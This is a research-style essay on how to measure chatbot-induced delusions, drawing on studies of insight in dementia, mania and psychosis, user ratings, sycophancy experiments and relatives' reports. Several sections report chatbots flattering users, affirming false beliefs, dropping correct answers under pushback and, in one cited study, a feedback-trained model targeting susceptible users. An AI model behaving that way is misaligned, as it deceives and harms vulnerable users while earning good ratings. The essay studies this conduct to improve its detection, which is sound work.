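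Rocca and colleagues report that 17.6% of patients disagreed with their caregivers. This figure is weak evidence of how well the two groups agreed, because a pair counted as disagreeing if their difference fell outside limits calculated from the spread of differences in the sample. Such limits are designed to contain about 95% of pairs, however good or bad the agreement is. With three scales, about 14% of pairs would fall outside the limits on at least one if disagreements on the three were unrelated. The small average differences are better evidence, as are the concordance coefficients, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

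The Italian patients probably did better partly because of how they lived. They were stable outpatients, two-thirds had follow-up visits at least monthly, and most were in close contact with a caregiver. Rocca and colleagues suggest that the caregiver constantly made the patient aware of his limits. A man whose mother tells him every week that he can't manage money may report this accurately because he has heard it so often. Brooks, by contrast, spent more than ten hours a day with a chatbot that told him he was a genius.

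The two bodies of evidence also conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, patients tend to describe their problems as milder than others do. Bucci and colleagues found the largest underestimates among patients with worse cognitive impairment and more severe psychotic symptoms, which is consistent with the CATIE results. Mood also affects self-ratings. In most of the studies in Harris and colleagues' review that examined depression, more depressed patients rated themselves lower, which brought some closer to their informants' ratings and made others too pessimistic. An elated chatbot user may well rate themselves too highly.

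Harris and colleagues warn against assuming that the patient is wrong whenever a self-report disagrees with a test or a clinician's judgment. Someone with a poor memory may fail a laboratory test but still manage at home with lists and reminders, which a clinician who sees him only in a clinic may miss. Self-reports also predict later events such as psychiatric admissions and self-harm, so they contain information even when they do not match the tests.

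### When awareness fades in dementia

Neurologists often measure unawareness with a discrepancy score. The patient and an informant close to them answer the same questions about the patient's difficulties, and the researcher subtracts the patient's rating from the informant's. A positive score means the informant reports more problems than the patient does.

Vannini, Hanseeuw and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory of Unawareness of Memory Decline*, applied this method to 2,379 members of Colombian families, some of whom carry a gene variant that causes early Alzheimer's disease. Carriers develop dementia at a median age of 49. The questionnaire had 15 items, such as how often the person forgets names, and a maximum score of 45. Relatives without the variant reported more memory problems (13.7 points on average) than their partners in the study did (9.8), which gives a discrepancy of −3.9.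 Carriers who were already impaired scored themselves at 23.7, while their partners scored them at 32.1, a discrepancy of +8.4. (Vannini and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so their published scores have the opposite sign.)

The impaired carriers were unaware of how bad their memory was, but they still reported far more problems than their healthy relatives. A survey comparing the two groups would have detected their impairment but underestimated its severity.

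Carriers complained more than their partners until about age 35 and less than their partners from about age 43, six years before the typical onset of dementia. Vannini and colleagues compared people of different ages rather than following each person over time. They cite two studies that did follow people over time. In one, awareness began to fall 2.6 years before dementia, and in the other, patients became clearly unaware 3.2 years before it. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies and describes a similar course, often with heightened awareness early on, but the methods varied too much for firm clinical conclusions. Still, people can lose awareness years before they are diagnosed, so the lack of a diagnosis does not guarantee that a self-report is accurate.

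Whether informants are better than patients at predicting decline depends on the stage of the disease. Among the Colombian carriers as a whole, partners' reports correlated more strongly with memory tests (0.64) than self-reports did (0.46). *Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness* found that informants' reports were best at distinguishing the stages of Alzheimer's disease, but could not be used to identify people who had signs of the disease in the brain and no symptoms.

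Before symptoms are obvious, self-reports and informant reports are closer in accuracy. *Participant and informant memory-specific cognitive complaints predict future decline and incident dementia* (Numbers, Crawford and colleagues, 2020) followed 873 older Australians without dementia for six years and found that memory complaints from either source predicted decline. *Evaluating self- and informant-reported complaints as predictors of cognitive progression* studied a Czech cohort of 261 people who had memory complaints but normal test results, and found that total scores from both sources predicted decline modestly. Two of the informants' answers predicted it better than the totals did: whether the person's memory had changed, and whether it was worse than that of people the same age. In *Discrimination between stability and worsening in participants without objective cognitive impairment*,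 a Spanish study of about 130 people, the two sources were about equally accurate overall, but informants wrongly flagged 25% of the people who stayed well (specificity 0.75), compared with 8% for self-reports (specificity 0.92).

The gap between self-reports and informants' reports can be informative. *Measurement of Dimensions of Self-awareness of Memory Function* (Mimmack, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2023) found that among 436 older adults with normal cognition, those who were less aware of their memory problems were more likely to progress to symptomatic disease, while heightened awareness did not predict progression. But as *The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening* points out, a discrepancy score treats the informant as the better judge. An informant's anxiety or depression can also produce a gap.

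### Mania and changing insight

Mania is probably a closer parallel than dementia to some chatbot cases, including Brooks's, in which one psychiatrist saw signs of a manic episode. Insight can change within a single manic episode. A person may recognize the first sleepless nights as a warning, lose that recognition as his mood rises, and regain it weeks later when he sees on his bank statement how much he spent. The same questionnaire could therefore give three different results within two months.

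There is less evidence on how accurately people report on themselves during mania. Harris and colleagues describe one study in which people with schizophrenia overestimated their social functioning no more than people with bipolar disorder did, so the problem isn't limited to schizophrenia. But a comparison of two groups cannot show how one person's answers change as an episode develops.

Clinicians use self-report for mania. The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale has items on cheerfulness, confidence, sleep, talking and activity, but none on whether the person is ill. This suits mania because its symptoms can feel like improvements. Someone who sleeps three hours a night and feels wonderful will answer no when asked about trouble sleeping, but may readily say that he needs only three hours.

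### When healthy people say yes

Self-report can also produce far too many cases. Kendler, Gallagher and Abelson (1996) analyzed a national American survey in which 28.4% of 5,877 people said yes to at least one screening question about psychotic symptoms. The estimated lifetime rate of psychosis, excluding psychosis that is part of a mood disorder, was 2.2% when a computer program applied diagnostic rules to the interviews and 0.7% when a senior clinician reviewed the answers and the follow-up interviews.

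In a group of 1,000 people, 284 would say yes, the computer would diagnose 22 and the clinician would diagnose 7. Even if all 7 were among the 284, the clinician would have found a psychotic illness in only about one in 40 of the people who said yes. The clinician also agreed with only about 10% of the computer's more specific diagnoses of schizophrenia or a similar, shorter illness, and found some form of psychosis in 37% of the people given those diagnoses.

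Many people took the questions literally. Some who said they heard things other people couldn't hear meant they had good hearing. Chatbots will make this problem worse. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, asks whether people sometimes feel that an item in a magazine or on television was meant for them personally. A yes may be a sign of delusion in a television viewer, but a chatbot user who says this about the chatbot's replies is correct, because the replies are written for that user. Questions about whether a machine talks to people, knows private things about them or answers their thoughts have the same defect.

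Asking for an example after every yes would catch many of these misunderstandings. Kendler and colleagues conclude that accurate assessment may require detailed context for a clinician to review. But the clinician's verdict is not a neutral standard either, because the clinician was more likely to confirm the computer's diagnosis if the person had been in the hospital, had taken antipsychotic drugs or had been ill for a long time. A chatbot user who has held a belief for three weeks and has never seen a psychiatrist has none of that history.

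### Questions that depend less on insight

Harris and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia reported most accurately on concrete matters that were part of their current lives, such as personal hygiene, or work skills if they had a job. They were less accurate about abstract matters such as relationships. Harris and colleagues therefore recommend asking about specific behavior, as soon after it as possible. A survey of chatbot users can apply this by asking for facts and leaving the judgment to the researcher:

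| Subject | Question that requires insight | Question that requires less insight |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Is the chatbot harming your sleep? | When did you fall asleep on each of the last three nights? |
| Money | Are you spending too much because of it? | What did you pay for last week because of something you discussed with it? |
| Contact | Are you becoming isolated? | Whom did you spend time with yesterday, and for how long? |
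| Belief | Could you be deluded? | What is the most important thing you have learned from it, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100? |

These questions should come before any question about illness. A user who has just read that he may be delusional has a reason to quit the survey or make his later answers sound normal. This order will not help with someone who is already hiding his plans, as James was, but it may keep others from becoming defensive.

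A questionnaire should also record separately how sure the person is of the belief and how much it upsets him. The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) interview has a delusions section with six items, each scored from 0 to 4. Two cover how much the person thinks about the belief, two cover distress, one covers conviction and one covers disruption to his life. Researchers often add up the scores, but the total can hide the most important changes. Suppose an excited user scores 4 and 4 for preoccupation, 4 for conviction, 0 and 0 for distress, and 1 for disruption. A month later he has almost abandoned the belief and is ashamed of it. He now scores 2 and 2 for preoccupation, 1 for conviction, 3 and 3 for distress, and 2 for disruption. His total is 13 both times, so it doesn't show that he is recovering. If the survey had measured only distress, he would seem to have got worse.

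In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, participants first summed up their belief in a sentence of their own, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home", and then answered the PSYRATS questions about that sentence. Chatbot users could do the same without having to agree that their belief is a delusion.

Researchers should also repeat the questions, since a single answer cannot show whether awareness is fading or returning. *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild-to-moderate dementia* (Alexander, Martyr and Clare, 2022) measured awareness three times over two years. That is too infrequent for chatbot users, because Brooks's whole episode would have fitted between two of the assessments. The trial *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions* is a better model. It combined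 interviewers' ratings and questionnaires with short sets of questions that patients answered during daily life. For chatbot users, a few questions each week and another round some months later would record the period of belief and the person's later view of it.

### Where the comparison with anosognosia fails

Everyone in CATIE and the Italian studies had a psychiatric diagnosis and had agreed to take part in research on it, whereas most chatbot users have no diagnosis. The patients had probably heard many times from doctors and relatives that they were ill, and some had come to accept it. A chatbot user a few weeks into a new belief may have been told so only once, by one relative. CATIE's finding that only 10% of patients had seriously distorted self-ratings therefore can't be used to estimate the share among chatbot users, which could be higher or lower.

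Unawareness in dementia also involves physical damage to the brain. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, a research review, links it to damage in particular frontal and temporoparietal regions. Robert Wilson and colleagues examined the brains of 385 study participants after death, in work summarized in Neuroscience News' *Awareness of Memory Loss Can Decline*. Memory awareness had declined in people with certain kinds of damage, such as the protein tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease, with no evident decline in people without such damage. Memory loss may itself contribute. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the theory that people with Alzheimer's disease cannot store new information about their failures, and so continue to judge themselves by what they used to be able to do. Brooks, by contrast, remembered his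 doubts and kept raising them.

Even patients with brain disease may deny a problem for reasons other than lack of awareness. In *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*, Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024) argue that culture and emotional state can lead people to underreport their problems, and that researchers should measure denial as well as anosognosia. A chatbot user who says he is fine because he is afraid of losing his job or his access to the chatbot does not lack awareness.

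The most important difference is that a person can be badly wrong without any deficit of awareness. The simulated user in the "delusional spiraling" model reasoned perfectly and still became certain of a falsehood because she trusted a biased source. She had no illness to be unaware of. Someone who has only been misled should report his sleep, spending and contacts about as well as anyone else, and should change his mind when a source he trusts gives him good evidence, as Brooks did after he consulted Gemini. Someone with a deficit like the one in dementia may also misreport the facts of his own life, and feedback may not help him.

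Some chatbot users probably fit each description, and a person may move from one to the other if weeks of little sleep bring on mania. Researchers can check the factual part by comparing the bedtimes users report with the times of their last messages each night.

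## What ratings, complaints and user surveys miss

Chatbot companies already collect complaints, satisfaction surveys, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual replies. These record only what the user thought of the chatbot at the time.

### Thumbs-up for a false belief

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They used a language model to grade each conversation's potential for harm and to look for signs that harm had occurred. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the 79.8% share across the whole sample.

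| Conversations in which | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions was moderate or severe | Above average for all three |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a value judgment at odds with their own values | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

We would expect this pattern if people can regret a message immediately but can regret a belief only after they give it up. A safety team that read only the conversations with a thumbs-down would miss about four in five or more of the conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief.

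Part of the contrast in ratings comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They identified distorted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and someone who writes "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which they used as one sign of an adopted belief, tend to come from satisfied users. The grades for harm potential also depend somewhat on the user's reaction, because a conversation gets a lower grade if the user disputes the false claim.

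The pattern in the ratings has other possible explanations. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may give a high rating for help with a cover letter even if the same conversation also confirmed his fears about a colleague. People who rate conversations may differ from those who never do. Nobody rated an alternative reply, so users might have liked a more careful answer just as much. Differences between topics are a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain.

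Timing could also explain some of the difference. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and averaged about 83% from June to October. Harm potential also rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. If most of the flagged conversations came from June to October, their thumbs-up share would be about three points above the overall average even if users had no preference for them. Comparing flagged conversations with others from the same month would remove this problem.

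The two trends also show that a satisfaction score can mislead. Someone who looked only at the thumbs ratings would have concluded that Claude was getting better throughout 2025, and it may well have been at most tasks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users report fewer of them, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback. The rise in harm potential may therefore partly reflect a change in who was rating and what they rated.

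### What people reward in experiments

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by giving similar people different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. Other Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the other users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either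 justified or unjustified.

| Effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

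Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they praised its objectivity about as often as other participants praised the objectivity of the critical chatbot. A survey asking users whether a chatbot is unbiased would therefore be a poor way to detect sycophancy.

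Trust is also a poor measure of influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed their judgment just as much. A user who tells a survey that he is skeptical of what the chatbot writes may still be swayed by it.

The 9% figure is the gap between a chatbot that always approved and one that always disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap between a flattering chatbot and a balanced one could be smaller. In the live chats, the critical chatbot disapproved whatever the facts were, so some of the participants who came away surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment because Reddit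 users had judged them independently.

These were single conversations about ordinary quarrels, unlike Brooks's three weeks with a chatbot. But people gave higher ratings to the replies that had just made them less willing to apologize, which shows that ratings can miss harm even when users have no disorder and no loss of insight.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an unmodified chatbot, which these experiments lacked. Naveed and Fain instructed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard.

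Under pressure, the objective version gave correct final answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants still rated the objective version lowest on respect and satisfaction, giving it an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified version. One reason may be that it made people doubt themselves. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the unmodified version.

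Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. The objective version of the chatbot may also have seemed cold, because the instructions changed its tone as well as how readily it disagreed.

The more worrying result for measurement is that Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction between the unmodified version and the strongly sycophantic one, although the second abandoned the truth almost every time someone pushed back. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. But satisfaction scores would have given a company almost no basis for choosing between these two versions. In a separate study of 198 people who wrote emails with the chatbots' feedback, the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably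 either, so checking users' work would not always reveal the problem.

### When ratings shape the next model

Companies also use ratings to train new models and to decide which ones to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' feedback and released the update.

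OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later, after ChatGPT had started to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI initially judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Returning to the earlier version did not solve the whole problem, since Brooks asked his question about pi on May 6, eight days after the withdrawal began.

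Developers can also use human feedback indirectly, through a preference model, which learns from people's choices between replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favored replies that could disempower users. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. For each, another version of Claude wrote up to 32 candidate replies, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. With one candidate, the preference model has no influence. Increasing N gives it more replies to choose from, which imitates the effect of stronger training.

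The share of disempowering replies changed little as N increased. It should have risen clearly if the preference model had shared the bias in the thumbs data, or fallen if the model had protected users. One possible reason it changed so little is that Anthropic had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, which is a broader goal than pleasing the user. But the model still sometimes preferred the disempowering reply, so a developer could not rely on it to remove the problem.

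The test provides little evidence about delusions in particular. The invented conversations ranged from conspiracy theories to household chores, and a flat average could hide opposite trends for different subjects. In one example, a tired user who has not eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies tell him to eat first, but the preference model scores the one that simply gives orders at 0.838 and the one that leaves the choice to him at −0.139. Many people would agree with that ranking. The language model that classified the replies also sometimes labeled them inconsistently for no apparent reason.

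A single rating also covers parts of a reply that a developer needs to judge separately. *Position* (2026) argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. Suppose a frightened user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that comforts him and also agrees that someone is following him. He may have valued only the comfort, but training on his rating rewards the agreement too.

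Averages can also hide who is affected. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which training on user feedback produced a model that targeted susceptible users when it had information about their traits. The paper reproduces this effect in its own training setup. Such a model could treat most users well, harm a few, and get good ratings from all of them.

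### Accounts given after recovery

Users who no longer believe a delusion can describe harm that their ratings missed. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users who say they have been through such a spiral. Participants often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive work on a theory. The chatbot's strong validation sometimes led them to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Some contacted outsiders or sought patents, and some lost sleep or money.

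A chat log may contain many of these events, but it often lacks the reasons for them. In the 60- to 90-minute interviews, participants described dismissing the concerns of relatives and other people around them. According to the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), one participant described AI's appeal as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen". Another, who would look like a loyal customer in a company's usage statistics, said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them."

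The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community for people who have had such experiences, and someone who still believes has little reason to join one. People who recovered privately and would rather forget the episode are probably missing as well. Interviews also exclude people who have died, whereas their chat logs can still be read; one of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied took their own life. Since everyone interviewed had come to see the episode as a spiral, the study also provides no estimate of how many people ever do.

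If the most affected users write the least, screening out written accounts that lack detail also removes some of the cases that researchers most want to understand. Morrin and colleagues discarded 42 of the 137 responses that users sent about themselves, because they were empty, duplicated or lacking in detail, but only 10 of the 100 that came from other people.

Memory may also change what people report. By the time they report, they know how things turned out, and they may remember being more certain, or more doubtful, than they were at the time. One participant said that the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity", using a psychiatric term they may have learned afterwards. Another said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral", so the chatbot may have influenced that participant's account of its effects.

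Support groups offer people company and help them describe what happened, but they may also teach them a standard story. Sociologists encountered this problem in the 1980s when they studied people who had left the Unification Church and similar religious groups. Surveys by Trudy Solomon (1981) and James Lewis (1986) found that former members who had gone through "deprogramming", or had contact with organizations opposed to such groups, tended to give more negative accounts and to describe themselves as brainwashed. An account can depend on whom a person has talked to since leaving, but these surveys do not prove that the organizations changed anyone's memory. Families may have intervened in the worst cases, and unhappy former members may have sought out these organizations.

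Researchers can reduce this problem for chatbot users because the original conversations often survive. Before a participant rereads his log, they can ask him when the belief began, when he first doubted it and what his family said, then compare his answers with the log. They can also record when he joined a support group and what he had already read about "AI psychosis". Finally, they can compare group members' accounts with those of people who recovered without a group. Where the two sets of accounts match and the logs confirm them, the shared story is probably accurate.

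### Which signals to keep and when to ask again

None of these signals is worthless, but each suits only some purposes:

| Signal | Useful for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down and complaints | Finding harm that users recognize, such as regretted messages | Estimating how common harm is |
| Thumbs-up | Choosing which conversations with high harm potential to read | Clearing a conversation of harm |
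| Satisfaction and trust scores | Finding out whether the tone puts people off | Judging accuracy or influence |
| Accounts after recovery | Learning the order of events, the reasons and the losses to check | Estimating how many users are harmed or recover |

A company should also ask users about the same conversation more than once. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Brooks reversed his opinion within three weeks, so it would be reasonable to follow up after one month and again after six. The company should keep every rating, because the useful information is how they change.

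Suppose 200 users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with high harm potential, and the company later asks them to rate those conversations again. Of the 120 who reply, 24 (20%) now give a thumbs-down. The share among all 200 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 80 changed their minds, to 52%, if all of them did. The company should publish the whole range, because users who deleted their accounts in anger and users still absorbed in a delusion are both likely to ignore the request. A second thumbs-up does not rule out harm either, since the user may still hold the belief.

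A fall in complaints is harder to interpret. The number of complaints depends on how many users are harmed, how many of them notice, and how many of those who notice take the trouble to write. Very different changes can therefore produce the same fall. In this example, a company received 50 complaints before an update and 35 after it:

| | Users harmed | Share who notice | Share of those who complain | Complaints |
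|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| After, if the chatbot became safer | 700 | 10% | 50% | 35 |
| After, if it became more persuasive | 1,400 | 5% | 50% | 35 |
| After, if the complaint form became harder to find | 1,000 | 10% | 35% | 35 |

Public criticism also misses harm that people do not notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online comments by people who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery. If a new version flattered people more subtly, fewer of them could comment on it even if the harm did not fall.

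To tell these explanations apart, the company needs evidence that does not depend on users noticing harm. It can give the old and new versions the same stored conversations, as *DelusionEval* does, and count how often each one affirms a false belief. It can ask a random sample of users who never complained the concrete questions about sleep, money and contact. It can also check unrelated complaints, such as those about billing. If those also fell by 30%, the complaint form is a more likely explanation than a safer chatbot.

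## Collecting reports from relatives, partners and friends

Allan Brooks's brother was alarmed by what was happening to him in May 2025, but his best friend was thrilled. Researchers who question the people around a user will hear from both alarmed and enthusiastic informants. They need to know how much informants and users normally disagree before they can interpret a disagreement.

### How well people and their informants agree

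Thomas Achenbach and colleagues at the University of Vermont searched 51,000 articles for correlations between adults' reports of their own psychological problems and reports by people who knew them, and found such correlations in only 108. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* summarizes the results, published in 2005. When both people answered questionnaires with similar content, the correlation averaged 0.43 for internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression, 0.44 for externalizing problems, such as aggression, and 0.68 for substance use. When the questionnaires differed, the average was 0.30.

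Agreement about children is lower. A 2015 meta-analysis by Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues combined 341 studies in which different people, such as parents, teachers and the children themselves, rated the same child. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* gives its average correlation as 0.28, with 0.25 for internalizing problems and 0.30 for externalizing ones. Informants agreed more when problems were easy to observe and when they knew the child from the same setting, as two parents do.

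The figure for substance use may also be high because drinking leaves signs a wife can notice, such as the smell of alcohol or empty bottles. Agreement about chatbot use could easily be lower, because a wife who sees her husband typing on his phone can't tell whether he is answering emails or warning a security agency about his discoveries.

*Collateral Reports and Cross-Informant Agreement about Adult Psychopathology in 14 Societies* (Rescorla, Achenbach and colleagues, 2016) compared 8,302 adults' reports of their own problems with reports from one informant each, and found an average correlation of 0.47. In every society, people reported more problems than their informants did, as did the healthy relatives in the Colombian dementia study. An informant who reports more problems than the user does therefore goes against the usual pattern. That is a reason to look more closely but not proof,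 because informants in every society also commonly reported high levels of problems that the person's own answers did not confirm.

In the same study, the problems that people in each society rated highest in themselves were almost exactly the ones that informants rated highest (a correlation of 0.92). But within individual pairs, the average agreement about which problems the person had was only 0.39. Comparing the average user with the average informant can therefore show close agreement even if many of the pairs disagree.

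Living together does not guarantee agreement either. *Item Analysis of the Behavior Rating Inventory of Executive Function‐Adults Version* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 70 questions about everyday planning and self-control from 197 people with schizophrenia in Taiwan and 194 caregivers, each of whom had lived with the patient for the past five years. Agreement on single questions, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.02 to 0.33. It was lowest for having trouble thinking of another way to solve a problem, which happens inside a person's head, and highest for getting upset easily, which other people can see. The caregivers in the large Italian study agreed with patients far more closely, but that study compared total scores, in which errors on single questions partly cancel out.

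### Why a correlation cannot show who is right

If the errors in the user's report and the informant's report are unrelated, the correlation between the two reports is the product of their correlations with the truth. Achenbach's average of 0.43 would therefore fit equally well if both reports correlated with the truth at about 0.66, or if the user's correlated at 0.95 and the informant's at 0.45, or the reverse.

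Informants and users often make related errors, too. An informant who knows only what the user has told her will repeat his mistakes, so their reports will agree closely. In mid-May, Brooks and his best friend would both have told a researcher that Brooks was probably onto something important.

Correlations also ignore gaps that are the same for everyone. If every user reported half the hours that the informant did, the correlation would be 1. A correlation can also be low because one group's scores barely vary. For *Insight into schizophrenia*, Gigante and Castel (2004) interviewed 40 patients in São Paulo and a family member of each, and scored both on how well they recognized the patient's illness. Family members averaged 13.0 out of 14 and patients 8.75. On the part of the scale that measures whether someone recognizes psychotic experiences as abnormal, the two sets of scores had a correlation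 of −0.14. Family members averaged 3.6 out of 4 on that part, and their scores varied too little to correlate with the patients', so the low correlation does not mean that they were guessing.

To find out who is right, a researcher needs a third measure that depends on neither person. The psychologist Simine Vazire has used such measures in several studies. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she had 165 people rate themselves and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then tested the participants in a laboratory. To measure anxiety, she had them give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while a camera recorded their nervous hand and mouth movements, as she explains in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010).

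Vazire found that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, which she calls "evaluative" traits because people care whether they have them. She had argued that friends should also be better judges of visible behavior, but she found no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness. Friends tended to rate participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves, but they gave the highest ratings to the people who did best on the tests. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views had almost no relationship to reality.

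A user who thinks a chatbot has revealed his genius is judging his own intelligence, the kind of trait that healthy people also judge badly in themselves. His friends probably know better how clever he is compared with other people, but that does not qualify them to check a theory about encryption, as the case of Brooks's best friend shows. Vazire's results suggest that the user is a better source than his friends on how frightened or ashamed he is.

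In another study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days. Overall, participants and those close to them described the participants' daily behavior about equally accurately, but participants knew better how much they argued, and the others knew better how often participants went to class. For chatbot users, the conversation log can partly replace the recorder. Moore and colleagues report that many of the people who gave them logs also took part in interviews, and that their accounts matched the logs. But most had already come to think that a chatbot had harmed them, so this is weak evidence about users who deny being harmed.

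### What users and relatives told the Human Line

Morrin and colleagues had no such pairs. They analyzed accounts that the Human Line support group collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 accounts about themselves. The other 90 came from 40 first-degree relatives, such as parents and siblings, 27 partners, eight friends, and 15 others, including ex-partners and in-laws.

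The paired clinicians marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published percentages count only features marked "present". Of the accounts, 102 (55%) described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The pairs agreed only moderately about delusions (kappa 0.52). Morrin and colleagues suggest this may be because short accounts written afterwards often leave out how firmly the person held the belief.

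The two groups of accounts differ enormously on some subjects and hardly at all on others. So do the two forms, which the supplement to the paper reproduces:

| Feature | Users' accounts | Others' accounts | What the forms asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Both had a tick box; only the form for others also had a direct question |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | Neither asked |
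| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | Both had a tick box for divorce; others also answered a question about withdrawing from relationships |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Users: what the chatbot had claimed. Others: what the person had said about it |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | Only users answered a question about this |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | Both had a tick box; users also had an open question that gave it as an example |

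The two columns describe different people, so the gap of 53.9 percentage points, like those of 37.9 for loss of insight and 28.9 for relationship breakdown, does not measure how much harm users fail to notice. Users who wrote about themselves had a median age of 30, compared with 38 for the people whom others described, and were much more likely to have used Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Such differences could produce large gaps even if every account were accurate and complete. The Human Line removed all identifying details before it passed on the accounts, so nobody can match a user's account to one by his wife.

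Users also had far less prompting about isolation than relatives did. Relatives had to answer the question "Did they isolate themselves or stop engaging in real-world relationships?", with options from "Yes, significantly" to "Not at all". Users could report isolation by ticking one of 14 boxes or by bringing it up themselves. People generally report a problem more often when asked about it directly, so the difference between the forms explains part of the gap, but it is impossible to calculate how much.

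The hospital figures give a rough check on whether relatives simply wrote about much sicker people. If they had, their accounts should also contain many more admissions than users' accounts, but the two rates are almost the same. The groups may still differ in severity. Four of the relatives' accounts describe suicides, which no user could have reported, and some users may have been able to write only because a hospital stay had restored their insight. Still, the forms treated the two groups more evenly on admission than on isolation, and the gap is far smaller for admission.

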